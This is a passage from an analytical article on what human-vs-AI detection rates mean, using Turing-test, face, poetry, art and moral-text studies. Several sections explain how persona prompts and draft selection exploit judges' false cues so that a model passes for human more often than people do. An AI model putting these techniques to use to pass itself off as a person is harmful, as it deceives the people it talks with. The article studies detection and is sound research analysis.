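Some witnesses may hardly have tried, since they received the same fee or course credit whether they won or lost. Any who were so unresponsive that they lost to every machine would have lost to ELIZA too, and ELIZA won only 23% of its games. Even if 23% of witnesses were that unresponsive and GPT-4.5 beat them all, it must still have won about 65% of its games against everybody else. But this calculation can't rule out a milder lack of effort. A bored person who gives short, sensible answers will usually beat ELIZA, which soon stops making sense, but may still lose to a machine with a vivid character.

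Jones and Bergen defend the result by pointing to the variation among people. If any two real people competed, one would probably seem more human to the judges, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not a person. This is a good reply to the idea that a score above 50% is paradoxical, but it changes what the machine is imitating from people in general to one person. A machine that always plays the same introverted 19-year-old can pass for an ordinary witness in each conversation without resembling humans in general, because a hundred human witnesses would differ from one another.

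The judges had little chance to notice the repetition. Each met the character at most twice, once played by GPT-4.5 and once by LLaMA, and never learned which witness had been the machine. With feedback, some would surely have started to suspect witnesses like this. The machine's success rate could then have fallen below 50% even though its messages had not changed. Jones and Bergen also expect results to shift quickly as people's expectations of machines change.

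They also argue that superficial tricks cannot explain a pass, because the machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it meets. The slang example shows that this claim is too strong, since one habit of style is enough if judges give it a lot of weight and nothing else reveals the machine. The second condition is harder to meet. With the same persona, GPT-4.5 scored 73% and LLaMA 56%. When Rahimov and colleagues gave a much smaller model a similar prompt, judges chose it only 29% of the time. The persona seems to work only when the model can keep up a sensible conversation.

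Jones and Bergen suggest giving the human witnesses the persona too, to separate the effect of the character from that of the machine. They think people who role-played the same 19-year-old might have equalled GPT-4.5. If so, the machine's rate would fall to about 50%, and the extra 23 points would have come from the choice of character. If GPT-4.5 still won 73% of the time, judges would have to be responding to something other than the character, such as the speed of its replies or how well it stays in the role.

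## What would a success rate of 90% show?

Suppose a machine answers "toast" every time a judge asks what it had for breakfast. One person in five also says toast, and the rest give other answers, such as leftover curry or nothing. The judges in a paired test believe that the plainest answer must come from the human, so they pick the witness who said toast and toss a coin if both did. The machine wins outright in 80% of comparisons and by coin toss in half of the other 20%, so its success rate is 90%.

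At a success rate of 90%, judges are wrong nine times out of ten, so they must be responding to a real difference between the two sources. If they reversed every verdict, they would be right 90% of the time. They therefore separate the sources exactly as well as judges do at a success rate of 10%. The sensitivity (d') is 1.81 at 10% and −1.81 at 90%. Judges react to the toast in both cases, but at 90% they mistake it for a sign of the human.

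Judges who can tell the machine from the human could also produce a rate of 90% if they misread the instructions and picked the machine, or if the researchers coded their answers the wrong way round. Including a machine that is easy to identify, such as ELIZA, would reveal either mistake, because its success rate would also be far above 50%.

The symmetry does not hold in a single-witness test, where 90% might only mean that judges call nearly everybody human.

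### How different must the outputs be?

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much two sources differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) defines it as the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. An event can be any property of an output, such as saying "toast" or using more than ten words. In the example, the machine says "toast" 100% of the time and people say it 20% of the time. No other property differs more in probability, so the TV is 0.8. The TV is 0 for a perfect imitator and 1 for two sources that never produce the same output.

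The TV limits how often judges can be right or wrong. To see why, we can think of each source as drawing its outputs from two pools. It uses a pool shared by both sources with probability 1 − TV, and a pool of its own with probability TV.

1. In a paired test, both outputs come from the common pool with probability (1 − TV)². The judge then has no evidence about who wrote which, and picks the machine half the time on average.
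2. In the remaining comparisons, the most that can happen is that the judge picks the machine every time.
3. The success rate is therefore at most 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which multiplies out to 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.
4. The same argument limits the judge's accuracy, so the success rate can't be any further below 1/2 than it can be above it.

In one line, with vertical bars for the size of a difference in either direction:

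**|success rate − 1/2| ≤ TV − TV²/2**

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves the same limit for detectors, programs that give each text a score. It measures performance by the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, and therefore the detector's accuracy in a paired test. If the total variation distance is below 0.2, for example, even the best possible detector has an area below 0.7. The paper uses the limit to argue that detection will become harder as models improve.

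The formula also works in the other direction. If judges have achieved a certain success rate, the sources must differ by at least:

**TV ≥ 1 − √(1 − 2 × |success rate − 1/2|)**

For a rate of 90%, this is 1 − √0.2, or about 0.55. If each pair of outputs answers a different question, the figure applies to the average TV over the questions.

If a single output is equally likely to come from either source, the best possible judge would identify its source with an accuracy of 1/2 + TV/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) explains that no method beats comparing how probable the output is under each source.

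| Success rate in a paired test | TV is at least | Best possible accuracy with one output is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 40% or 60% | 0.11 | 55% |
| 27% or 73% | 0.27 | 63% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.55 | 78% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.86 | 93% |

If a machine has a true success rate of 90%, a judge who knew both sources perfectly could identify its outputs one at a time with at least 78% accuracy. For the toast machine, the judge's accuracy would be 90%, because they would answer "machine" whenever they saw toast and be right about every machine output and four out of five human ones.

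These figures are minimums, and the minimum for 50% is zero, so we can't infer from that rate how different the sources are. Judges who are poor at telling the sources apart can establish only a low minimum. In the experiment with Strange Stories, people mistook GPT-5's answer for the human's about 45% of the time, which shows only that the total variation distance (TV) was at least 0.05. The statistical classifier was right about 92.5% of the same pairs. Taken at face value, its accuracy raises the minimum to 0.61.

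The formula also requires the true success rate, which a study can only estimate. If judges pick the machine in 90 of 100 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 83% to 94%. At the lower end, the minimum TV is 0.41 instead of 0.55.

### Several outputs and live conversations

Differences are easier to see when the judge has several outputs from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the TV between two sets of independent outputs approaches 1 exponentially fast as the sets grow. Three different people would all say toast only 0.8% of the time (20% × 20% × 20%), so three toasts in a row would be strong evidence that the answers came from the machine.

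But outputs from one source often aren't independent. A person who eats toast every morning would also say so three times in a row. Sadasivan and colleagues similarly object that sentences in the same document are correlated, and that a teacher can't reasonably ask a student for several essays to find out who wrote the first.

The formula also assumes that the two outputs are independent and come from fixed distributions, which is a problem for live conversation. In a live paired test, a judge may ask one witness a question because of something the other just said, so the two conversations affect each other. A witness's replies also have no fixed distribution until someone chooses the questions.

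A simpler limit still holds if we compare everything on the judge's split screen when the human is on the left with everything on it when the human is on the right, rather than comparing single conversations. A 90% success rate requires the TV between these two situations to be at least 2 × 0.4, or 0.8. Reversing the verdicts would still give 90% accuracy, but somebody who reads only one of the conversations is no longer guaranteed 78% accuracy. The result also applies only to the questions that these judges asked. Judges who asked only "how are you?" would leave most of the differences between the witnesses unexplored.

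### Could 73% conceal a rate above 90%?

By the earlier calculation, GPT-4.5's 73% in Jones and Bergen's paired test could correspond to a rate of about 93% among the attentive judges. That figure rests on the extreme assumption that everyone who chose ELIZA was guessing, when many of them had reasons. In one game that Jones and Bergen reproduce, the judge was 87% confident that ELIZA was the human and wrote "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile". The hostile witness was apparently the real person, so the judge chose ELIZA because of a mistaken theory about how people behave.

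The assumption also looks doubtful when the two groups of participants are considered separately. On Prolific, ELIZA's rate was 27.4%, which would mean that 54.8% of judges guessed. If the same share guessed in GPT-4.5's games, half of them would have picked the real person, which is 27.4% of all judges. GPT-4.5 could then have scored at most 72.6%, but it scored 75.5%. The excess is small enough to be due to chance, but the assumption would still require that no attentive judge on Prolific recognised the person. Among the undergraduates, the same calculation gives a corrected rate of 80%.

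The corrected rate for both groups together would be about 80% if a quarter of all judges guessed, and about 75% if a tenth did. A rate in this range seems more believable than 93%. In the fifteen-minute replication, even the extreme assumption raises GPT-5's rate only from 59% to 64%.

At an observed rate of 90%, at most 20% of the judges could be guessing. Guessers pick the real person half the time, so if 20% of the judges guessed, they would account for the whole 10% of judgements that picked the real person, and all the other judges would have to choose the machine.

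### Why many judges make the same mistake

A rate far above 50% requires judges to share a mistake, because opposite mistakes cancel out. A shared mistake about a single habit is not always enough. In the earlier example, judges took slang as proof of a human, and 44% of people used it. A machine that used slang in every game would win all its games against the other 56% and half its games against the slang users, for a total of 78%. With a cue that is either present or absent, the machine can reach 90% only if at most 20% of people show the cue, as with toast. Most humans then don't fit the judges' idea of a typical human. If the cue comes in degrees, such as friendliness, the machine has to show more of it than 90% of people do.

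A machine can exploit such a mistake by choosing among its own drafts. A perfect imitator would use slang 44% of the time, just as people do. If it wrote four drafts and submitted one with slang whenever it could, slang would appear in 90% of its submissions (1 − 0.56⁴), and its success rate would rise from 50% to 73%. Although each draft would be indistinguishable from human writing, the submissions as a group could be distinguished from it because they would contain slang about twice as often.

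Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, studied which mistaken beliefs people hold about AI writing. They took Czech texts of many kinds, from fiction to blogs and transcribed speech, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o continue each one in the same style. They paired each continuation with the real next part of the text, cutting both to about 100 words. The 254 participants each saw 17 of these pairs and said which text was human, how confident they were and which was easier to read. One group received feedback after every pair and the other only at the end.

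Without feedback, people were right 55.4% of the time, so the machine's success rate was 44.6%. This average includes some judges who were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a bad strategy. When judges in this group chose the highest level of confidence, they were right less than half the time, so the machine's success rate was above 50% for the verdicts a reader would be most inclined to trust.

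The judges seemed to expect AI text to be formal and static, with many nouns and few verbs. They did better when the AI's text fitted this description and the human's was livelier, and worse when the styles were reversed. They also tended to credit the more readable text to the human. Their odds of being right were about eight times as high when they found the human's text easier to read as when they found the AI's easier.

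Milička and colleagues also describe earlier research on job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. Some features of the language helped to predict which profiles were AI-generated, but people also relied on features that didn't. Someone who knew these false cues could select AI profiles to match them, just as the imitator in the example selects drafts with slang.

Making a machine more human-like is different from exploiting a false cue. In *A moral Turing test*, researchers had GPT-3.5 shorten another model's answers to moral questions and add typing errors. The rewritten answers no longer differed significantly from people's in length or number of errors, and participants became worse at detecting them. These changes removed real differences, which moves a success rate towards 50%. To go far beyond 50%, the machine would have to write shorter answers or make more typing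 errors than people do.

Judges have also tended to make the same mistakes about very short outputs. In the experiment with economic games, raters did significantly worse than chance at recognising the model's decision in the Coordination Game, where players benefit from matching each other's choices. The lowest accuracy in Ramos's review was 28%, equivalent to a machine success rate of 72%, and came from 20 university instructors who tried to identify machine translations from English into Arabic. However, the figure covers only machine translations, so part of it may come from a general tendency to answer "human".

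### Faces that look more real than real ones

In the best-known example of judges making the same mistake, people judge some AI-generated faces to be real more often than real faces, an effect known as AI hyperrealism. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the explanation that Miller and colleagues gave in 2023: people perceive these AI faces as more average, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and take that as a sign that they are real.

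The faces came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two programs train against each other, one to produce faces and the other to distinguish them from photographs. Most people's features are fairly close to the average, and training exaggerates this tendency, so the first program makes too many ordinary-looking faces. The toast machine succeeds for the same reason: it gives the most typical human answer more often than humans do, and the judges take a typical answer as a sign that a human gave it.

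Gray and colleagues tested a newer GAN, StyleGAN3. In their paired test, people saw a real face and an AI face of apparently the same gender and ethnicity, and picked the one that was "not real". Two groups with ordinary face recognition skills, 119 people in all, were right 42% of the time, so the AI's success rate was 58%, significantly above chance in both groups. Super-recognizers, who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, were right 54% of the time. Gray and colleagues mention earlier evidence that super-recognizers rely less on how familiar or memorable a face seems, which would explain why the AI faces misled them less.

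In a separate single-witness version, people with ordinary skills judged about 70% of the AI faces to be real. Their average d' was close to −0.5, which means they judged real faces to be real less often than AI faces.

The effect depends on how the images were made. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) used faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise. The 172 participants saw one face at a time for less than three seconds. They called 74% of the real faces real but only 43% of the AI ones, and were right 65.5% of the time overall. Their d' of 0.85 corresponds, by the usual conversion, to a success rate of about 27% in a paired test. They had seen some labelled examples first, which may have helped.

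The averageness explanation is not settled either. Participants in this experiment rated the real faces as slightly less distinctive than the AI ones and more often judged them to be real, which fits the explanation. But a measure of how closely each image resembled the others did not predict how accurately people classified it. Ivory and colleagues also cite research in which statistical averageness did not reliably predict how real a face looks.

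AI voices have not yet outscored real ones in the same way. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that clones were not judged real more often than real voices, and participants in a study by Ivory and colleagues called real voices real more often than cloned ones (56% against 49%).

### Can feedback or training correct the mistake?

In principle, a few rounds of feedback could teach judges who are wrong 90% of the time to reverse their verdicts. Feedback has produced smaller improvements than that in experiments so far, though none of those experiments started with a success rate as high as 90%.

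Milička and colleagues had the clearest success with text. They told the feedback group after each pair which text was human, but did not explain any cues. This group was right 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for the group without feedback, so the machine's success rate was about 35% with feedback and 45% without it. The feedback group's odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair, while the other group did not improve.

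Feedback also changed how people made their mistakes. Nobody in the feedback group was consistently wrong, as some judges in the other group were, and high confidence now went with high accuracy. The formality of the text no longer significantly affected people's accuracy. They still favoured the more readable text, but much less strongly. This suggests that they dropped false beliefs as well as learning new cues. Immediate feedback had brought no improvement in the earlier research on profiles, but Milička and colleagues could find little information about the form it took.

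Gray and colleagues gave new groups about five minutes of training before the same face tests. Participants saw typical flaws in AI portraits, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practised on ten faces with feedback. In the paired test, trained people with ordinary skills were 48% accurate, compared with 42% for untrained people. Trained super-recognizers were 64% accurate, compared with 54% for untrained super-recognizers.

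For ordinary judges, the training removed the hyperrealism effect but did not enable them to identify the AI faces. The AI's success rate fell from 58% to 52%, which is not significantly different from chance. The training taught people to look for flaws, and when they couldn't find any, the attraction of an average-looking face may still have misled them. If it had taught them to reverse their verdicts, their accuracy would have risen from 42% to 58%. On 28 of the 80 AI faces, trained ordinary judges did worse than untrained ones.

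Training can also make people more suspicious of everything. Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, had 184 people classify 32 faces one at a time. Halfway through, about half of them were trained to check each face region by region for flaws, while the others had a coffee break. The AI faces came from an older GAN, StyleGAN2, and a diffusion model.

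| Share of faces that the trained group judged real | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Real faces | 78% | 63% |
| GAN faces | 75% | 37% |
| Diffusion faces | 11% | 5% |

The GAN's success rate before training was 75%, close to GPT-4.5's 73%, but it has a different meaning. It came mostly from people's willingness to call faces real, since they accepted real faces only slightly more often than GAN faces. After training, people were more suspicious and accepted fewer faces of every kind, including real ones. They also became better at telling GAN faces from real ones, with d' rising from about 0.10 to 0.67. The group that took a coffee break hardly changed. These figures are uncertain because each half of the experiment contained only four GAN faces.

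Overall accuracy improved much less, from 67% to 71% in the trained group, because extra mistakes about real faces offset much of the gain. Other training has also had modest results. Rehman and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment in which advice and feedback raised accuracy with GAN faces from near 50% to 59%. Gray and colleagues describe another in which three kinds of training led to accuracies of around 60%, not significantly different from the 51% in an untrained group. They did not check whether the benefits of their own training lasted, but they cite a different programme whose effect lasted at least 20 days.

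None of these experiments involved a live conversation, but Jones and Bergen suggest testing whether people can learn to detect AI with practice. Judges could learn to recognise GPT-4.5's persona, which was prompted to never end a sentence with a full stop, to leave out apostrophes and to usually reply in fewer than five words. Plenty of real people also type like this, so a judge who rejected every such witness would mistake some humans for machines.

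Simpler advice might be enough to help judges identify a machine with a success rate of 90%. Telling them "the one who seems more human is the machine" could reduce the rate to 10%. The machine's makers could then change its style, and judges would have to learn again how to identify it.

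## Do people take the output they prefer to be the human one?

People often take the output they prefer to be the human one, but not reliably enough for a preference rate to be used as a success rate. Suppose 100 managers each read two job applications, one by a person and one by a machine, and 80 of them prefer the machine's because it is clearer. If all the managers believe that people write more clearly than machines, those 80 will take the machine's application for the human's, and the machine's success rate will be 80%. If they all believe that machines write more clearly, the same 80 will recognise the machine's application, and its success rate will be 20%.

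Experiments have produced all four combinations of preference and attribution, although the coaching messages are a weak example:

| | Often taken for human | Usually recognised as a machine's |
|---|---|---|
| **People preferred the machine's output** | ChatGPT's poems | GPT-4's explanations of why an act is wrong |
| **People did not prefer it** | Coaching messages about losing weight | GPT-3.5's answers to questions with no moral stakes |

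### Poems that readers liked and credited to people

In 2024, Porter and Machery published two experiments comparing poems by well-known poets with poems by ChatGPT 3.5. In the first, participants only had to judge who had written each poem. They did slightly worse than chance, as the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes in a reply, *ChatGPT’s Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the five poems that readers were least likely to attribute to a person were all by real poets.

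In their second experiment, Porter and Machery also had people rate poems. Each of the 696 participants read five poems by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, Eliot and Lasky, and five that ChatGPT had written in the styles of other poets. Participants rated every poem from 1 to 7 on 14 qualities, such as how good, beautiful and moving it was. Porter and Machery told one group that named poets had written all the poems, and told another that an AI program had. They told the remaining 230 people nothing about who had written the poems, and asked them after rating each one whether it was by a human or an AI.

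In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the answers of those 230 people. The participants rated ChatGPT's poems 5.30 for quality on average, and the poets' poems 4.18. They judged 61% of ChatGPT's poems to be human work but 55% of the real ones, so their accuracy was 47.3%.

Porter and Machery think readers preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were more straightforward. Readers also expected to like human poetry better, so they took their enjoyment of a poem as a sign that a person had written it. They could then mistake a difficult poem by Eliot for a machine's nonsense.

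The ratings fit this account. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the probability that the reader judged it human rose by 11.5 percentage points. Chen and colleagues estimated this increase after adjusting for how human each poem seemed to readers overall and how readily each reader answered "human". The increase was almost the same for ChatGPT's poems and the poets' poems.

Liking was probably not the only influence, however. Readers rated ChatGPT's poems 1.12 points higher than the real ones. If each rating point raised the share of "human" verdicts by 11.5 percentage points, readers should have judged ChatGPT's poems human about 13 percentage points more often, but the difference was only 6. This suggests that if readers had liked both kinds equally, they would have judged the real poems human about 7 percentage points more often. They may have noticed something human in the real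 poems, but their enjoyment of ChatGPT's outweighed it. This estimate is rough because it is based on only ten poems.

### Favourite pictures

Chen and colleagues also analysed a much larger public test, which the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in 2024. Its 11,123 participants judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of which were AI-generated. The organiser had chosen well-regarded human works and removed AI images with obvious defects. The median participant was right 60% of the time. At the end, participants named their favourite picture.

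Of the 9,152 people who named a favourite picture and had judged it, 76.6% believed a human had made it. Of the people who judged the same pictures but preferred another, 54.6% believed this. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, Chen and colleagues estimate that people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The estimate was positive for all 50 pictures and nearly the same for AI-made and human-made favourites.

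In signal detection terms, liking a picture mostly lowered the judge's cut-off for calling it human. People called 87% of their human-made favourites and 68% of their AI-made favourites human. Others called the same pictures human 65% and 46% of the time. Both rates were about 22 points higher among fans, but d', which measures how well judges tell the two kinds apart, was only slightly higher, at about 0.66 compared with 0.49.

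Even among people with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and 80% of those who did thought it was human work. The link between preferring a work and judging it human was about as strong among people who said they mainly looked for errors, such as misshapen hands, as among those who said they treated good art as a sign of a human.

People in this test slightly preferred the AI pictures but more often judged the human pictures to be human. AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites, slightly more than their share of the test. If the test had contained equal numbers of each kind, the figure would have been about 54%. People judged 42% of the AI pictures to be human, against 63% of the human ones, which corresponds to a success rate of about 35% in a paired test. People tended to think a human had made their favourite, but each person named only one favourite and judged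 the other 49 pictures mostly on other grounds.

### Does liking cause the belief, or the belief the liking?

Neither dataset can settle this. In the picture test, people named their favourite after making all their judgements, so they may have chosen it from the pictures they already believed were made by humans. In the poetry experiment, the ratings came first, but readers knew from the consent page that the study was about authorship, so they could have started to suspect who or what wrote each poem as they read it.

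There is some evidence that liking a text leads people to believe a human wrote it, and some that believing a human wrote it leads them to like it more. Readers rated the quality of poems 0.81 points higher when told that a poet had written them than when told that an AI program had. Readers who were not told who wrote the poems rated the ones they believed were human 0.89 points higher than the others, so belief alone could produce a gap of about that size.

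Some readers, however, described taking a poem's good qualities as a sign of a human author, or its faults as a sign of a machine. In Porter and Machery's first experiment, people whose explanations mentioned beauty, emotion or meaning had answered "human" 90% of the time, compared with 7% for those who called a poem generic, soulless or boring. But only about an eighth of all explanations were of either kind.

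Chen and colleagues also consider two other explanations for the link between liking a work and thinking it human. People may want their answers to be consistent, or something else in the work, such as a sense of intention, may cause both. Chen and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers point out some other source of a person's pleasure. If people use their enjoyment as evidence of a human author, this should weaken the link.

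### Moral explanations that people preferred and recognised

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that people preferred a machine's writing and usually recognised it as a machine's. They showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts included robbing a passer-by at gunpoint and wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair and a university student wrote the other. The researchers picked the best of the answers from 68 students but used GPT-4's first answer every time.

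Participants first compared the passages without knowing that a machine was involved. For each pair they answered ten questions, such as which response they agreed with more and which author seemed more intelligent, and they could say they had no preference. Their answers favoured GPT-4 on seven questions. The other three, about compassion, emotion and bias, showed no significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked which it was.

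The published averages can be converted into preference rates by counting "no preference" as half a win:

| Question | GPT-4's rate |
|---|---|
| Which author is more intelligent? | 65% |
| Which response do you agree with more? | 61% |
| Which author is more compassionate? | 50% |
| Which response did the human write? | 29% |

The last figure is GPT-4's success rate. People identified the computer in 71% of judgements on average, with a range of 58% to 82% depending on the pair. The same people, reading the same passages, therefore gave GPT-4 a preference rate well above 50% but a success rate well below it.

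Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, but one comparison in their data counts against this. Participants preferred GPT-4 more strongly when the act was morally wrong, like the robbery, than when it only broke a convention, like the T-shirt. If quality had been the main clue, they should have recognised GPT-4 more often in the moral cases, but they did so slightly less often (about 70% against 73%).

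Style is at least as plausible an explanation. Around 70% of participants said the human and computer responses differed in word choice, and the same share mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. Nobody had asked GPT-4 to sound human, and doing so might have raised its success rate without changing the quality of its reasoning.

*A moral Turing test* shows that preference can also change with the topic while people still recognise the machine. Participants read answers from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, and earned a small bonus for each source they identified correctly. They were right 64% of the time when the machine answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. They agreed more with people on questions with no moral stakes, but more with the machines on the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push one person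 off a bridge to save five. With the newer model, they also identified sources more accurately on moral questions than on others.

The researchers describe a paradox in which people prefer the machine's moral judgements but deny that a machine wrote them. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because it comes from pooling the two models. In the hardest dilemmas, the preference for the machine's answers was significant only with the newer model, and the tendency to agree more with answers people believed were human was significant only with the older one.

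### Messages that people did not prefer but often took for human

Machine output can also pass for human when people rate it no better than human work. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, a study of messages for people trying to lose weight, participants in the second phase rated the human messages slightly more helpful, by 0.15 standard deviations, but mistook half of the AI messages for human ones.

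This is only a partial success for the machine, because they judged 62.5% of the real human messages to be human. A clearer example is the judge in Jones and Bergen's paired test who took ELIZA for the human because it was rude.

Equal quality doesn't guarantee a success rate near 50% either. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, readers saw no difference in quality between the human and AI texts in six of ten pairs, yet they identified the author correctly 76% of the time overall.

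### What 50% means when the question is which is better

If judges cannot declare a tie, a preference rate of 50% means that these judges chose the machine's work as often as the work of the particular people it was compared with. They may still find the machine's work easy to recognise.

The 50% limit for a perfect imitator doesn't apply to preference rates, because a machine's output can be better than a person's. A calculator, for example, is better than almost everyone at long division. Unlike a success rate of 90%, a preference rate of 90% therefore needs no special explanation, such as a fault in the experiment.

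Rates moderately above 50% are now common in small writing tasks. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters compared the titles of articles in leading medical journals with AI-written alternatives and preferred the AI's in 61.8% of 1,049 judgements. Five raters preferred the human titles overall.

OpenAI's GDPval applies the same kind of comparison to professional work. Experienced people from 44 occupations do realistic tasks from their jobs, and other experts in the same field compare the results with a model's without being told which is which. When OpenAI launched it in September 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

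These figures count ties in the model's favour, so a model that won as often as it lost would score above 50%. Claude lost 52.4% of its comparisons, so it lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. GPT-5.2 lost 29.1%, so it must have won more often than it lost unless at least 41.8% of its comparisons were ties. Neither score measures imitation, since an expert might recognise a model's report by its layout and still prefer it.

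OpenAI has also reported its models' persuasiveness as a percentile. Human evaluators rate arguments written by a model and by members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The percentile is the probability that a random argument from the model gets a higher rating than a random human one, so it is a preference rate. In the 2024 documentation for its o1 model, OpenAI put its models at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile and said that clearly superhuman performance would require a result above the 95th.

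A percentile of 85 means the model beats a random forum member 85% of the time. It doesn't mean the model would beat a skilled campaigner, or that it changes many minds. If most arguments on the forum are almost equally unpersuasive, a small but consistent advantage could produce a very high percentile.

Judges can also prefer work for reasons that have little to do with the quality a researcher cares about. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning entries from a very-short-story competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from the premise of each. In 505 comparisons, readers who did not know where the stories came from enjoyed GPT-4o's more 67% of the time.

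Readers also picked one of four definitions of kitsch and then said which story was kitschier. Those who defined kitsch as a play on stock emotions chose GPT-4o's story 85% of the time, compared with only 32% for those who defined it as bad art. All four groups still tended to enjoy GPT-4o's stories more.

Klinge and colleagues trace this to training, in which developers adjust language models towards the answers that people rate highly. This rewards competent, conventional and instantly accessible writing. They warn other researchers not to use enjoyment as the only measure of artistic value. Davis evidently agrees, since the title of his reply calls the AI poems incompetent and banal, although readers rated them above Shakespeare's and Eliot's.

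Training on human preferences is also a reason to expect preference rates and success rates to diverge. This training pushes a model towards what people like to read, which may be quite different from what people write.

### What happens when people know, or think they know, the author

Labels saying whether a human or an AI made something can change how much people like the same work. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested this with 1,682 adults in a study published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, each person read one of six short stories, three by human authors and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. The researchers told each reader either that a human had written the story or that an AI had, and for some readers this was false.

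ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Readers also gave higher ratings to any story they believed a person had written. The highest ratings therefore went to ChatGPT stories falsely labelled as human-written.

False labels are useful because they separate two effects that honest labels mix together. Let a be the advantage that the machine's work has when the labels are the same, and b the advantage of a human label. If the effects simply add up:

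**machine's lead with honest labels = a − b**

**machine's lead with the labels swapped = a + b**

In the poetry experiment, readers without labels preferred ChatGPT's poems by about 1.12 points (a), and labels shifted that gap by about 0.81 (b). ChatGPT's poems should then lead by about 0.3 points with honest labels and 1.9 with the labels swapped. A study that used only honest labels might conclude that readers had little preference, even though they liked ChatGPT's poems much better and disliked the idea of a machine poet.

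Sears and Weisberg also ran two experiments that tested whether readers could tell who had written unlabelled stories. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов*, a Russian news report, gives an accuracy of 39.93% for the 424 people in the first experiment and 51.97% for the 481 people in the second. If half the stories in each were human, people judged ChatGPT's stories to be human about 20 percentage points more often than the real ones in the first experiment, and about 4 points less often in the second. The first result resembles the one for poems, but the second suggests that this pattern is not very stable.

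Other researchers have found similar label effects. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought AI had helped write it. In *The impact of text topic and assumed human vs. AI authorship*, readers rated a supposed human author more competent than ChatGPT. The gap was larger for texts on moral topics (5.18 for the human against 4.40 for ChatGPT) than on technological ones (4.96 against 4.46).

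Chu and Liu gave people a human and a ChatGPT version of the same stories and varied the labels. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, from the University of Florida, summarises the effect of the labels. Chu also considers AI weaker than people at writing engaging stories, the opposite of what Sears and Weisberg's readers thought. The two studies used different stories, and only a handful each, so the choice of stories could easily determine which source is rated higher.

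Labelling a text as human or AI does not always change how people rate it. In *Perceptions of AI engaging in human expression*, people rated human-written jokes for funniness, with half of the ratings made under a human label and half under an AI label. The averages were 2.83 and 2.77, and the data were about seven times as likely if the label had no effect as if it had one. Perhaps a joke makes people laugh before they have time to think about who wrote it.

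Removing the labels may not remove the bias, because people who suspect that a machine is involved may guess which passages it wrote. Aharoni and colleagues guarded against this by collecting all the preferences before they mentioned a computer. They then asked participants who they thought had written the passages, and only seven of the 286 guessed that some came from an AI. If they had asked participants to identify the machine's passages first, some would probably have rated those passages lower.

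## How much does the rate depend on the judges, the human opponents and the rules?

In Jones and Bergen's paired test, GPT-4.5 had a success rate of 36% with a plain prompt and 73% with the teenage persona. The rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and it can also change with the judges, the human opponents and the rules.

In that experiment, the prompt mattered more than the model. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 22% and the newer model scored about 14 points higher. Adding the persona prompt raised the newer model's score by another 37 points.

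### One small model in two tests

Rahimov and colleagues, in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model from Meta, an easy test and a hard one. They ran it with and without a persona prompt that asked for typos, sarcasm, hesitation and personal anecdotes. The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

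In the easy test, each judge chatted with one partner for two minutes and then said whether it was a human or an AI. The partner was always the model, but judges did not know this. They earned 50 cents whatever they answered. In the hard test, each judge chatted with the model and a person side by side for five minutes. Participants first had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. If the judge was right, both the judge and the human witness earned another 50 cents, so the witness had a reason to help the judge.

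| Prompt | Easy test: single chat | Hard test: paired chat, quiz, bonus, more time |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 13 of 41 (32%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Persona | 23 of 41 (56%) | 9 of 31 (29%) |

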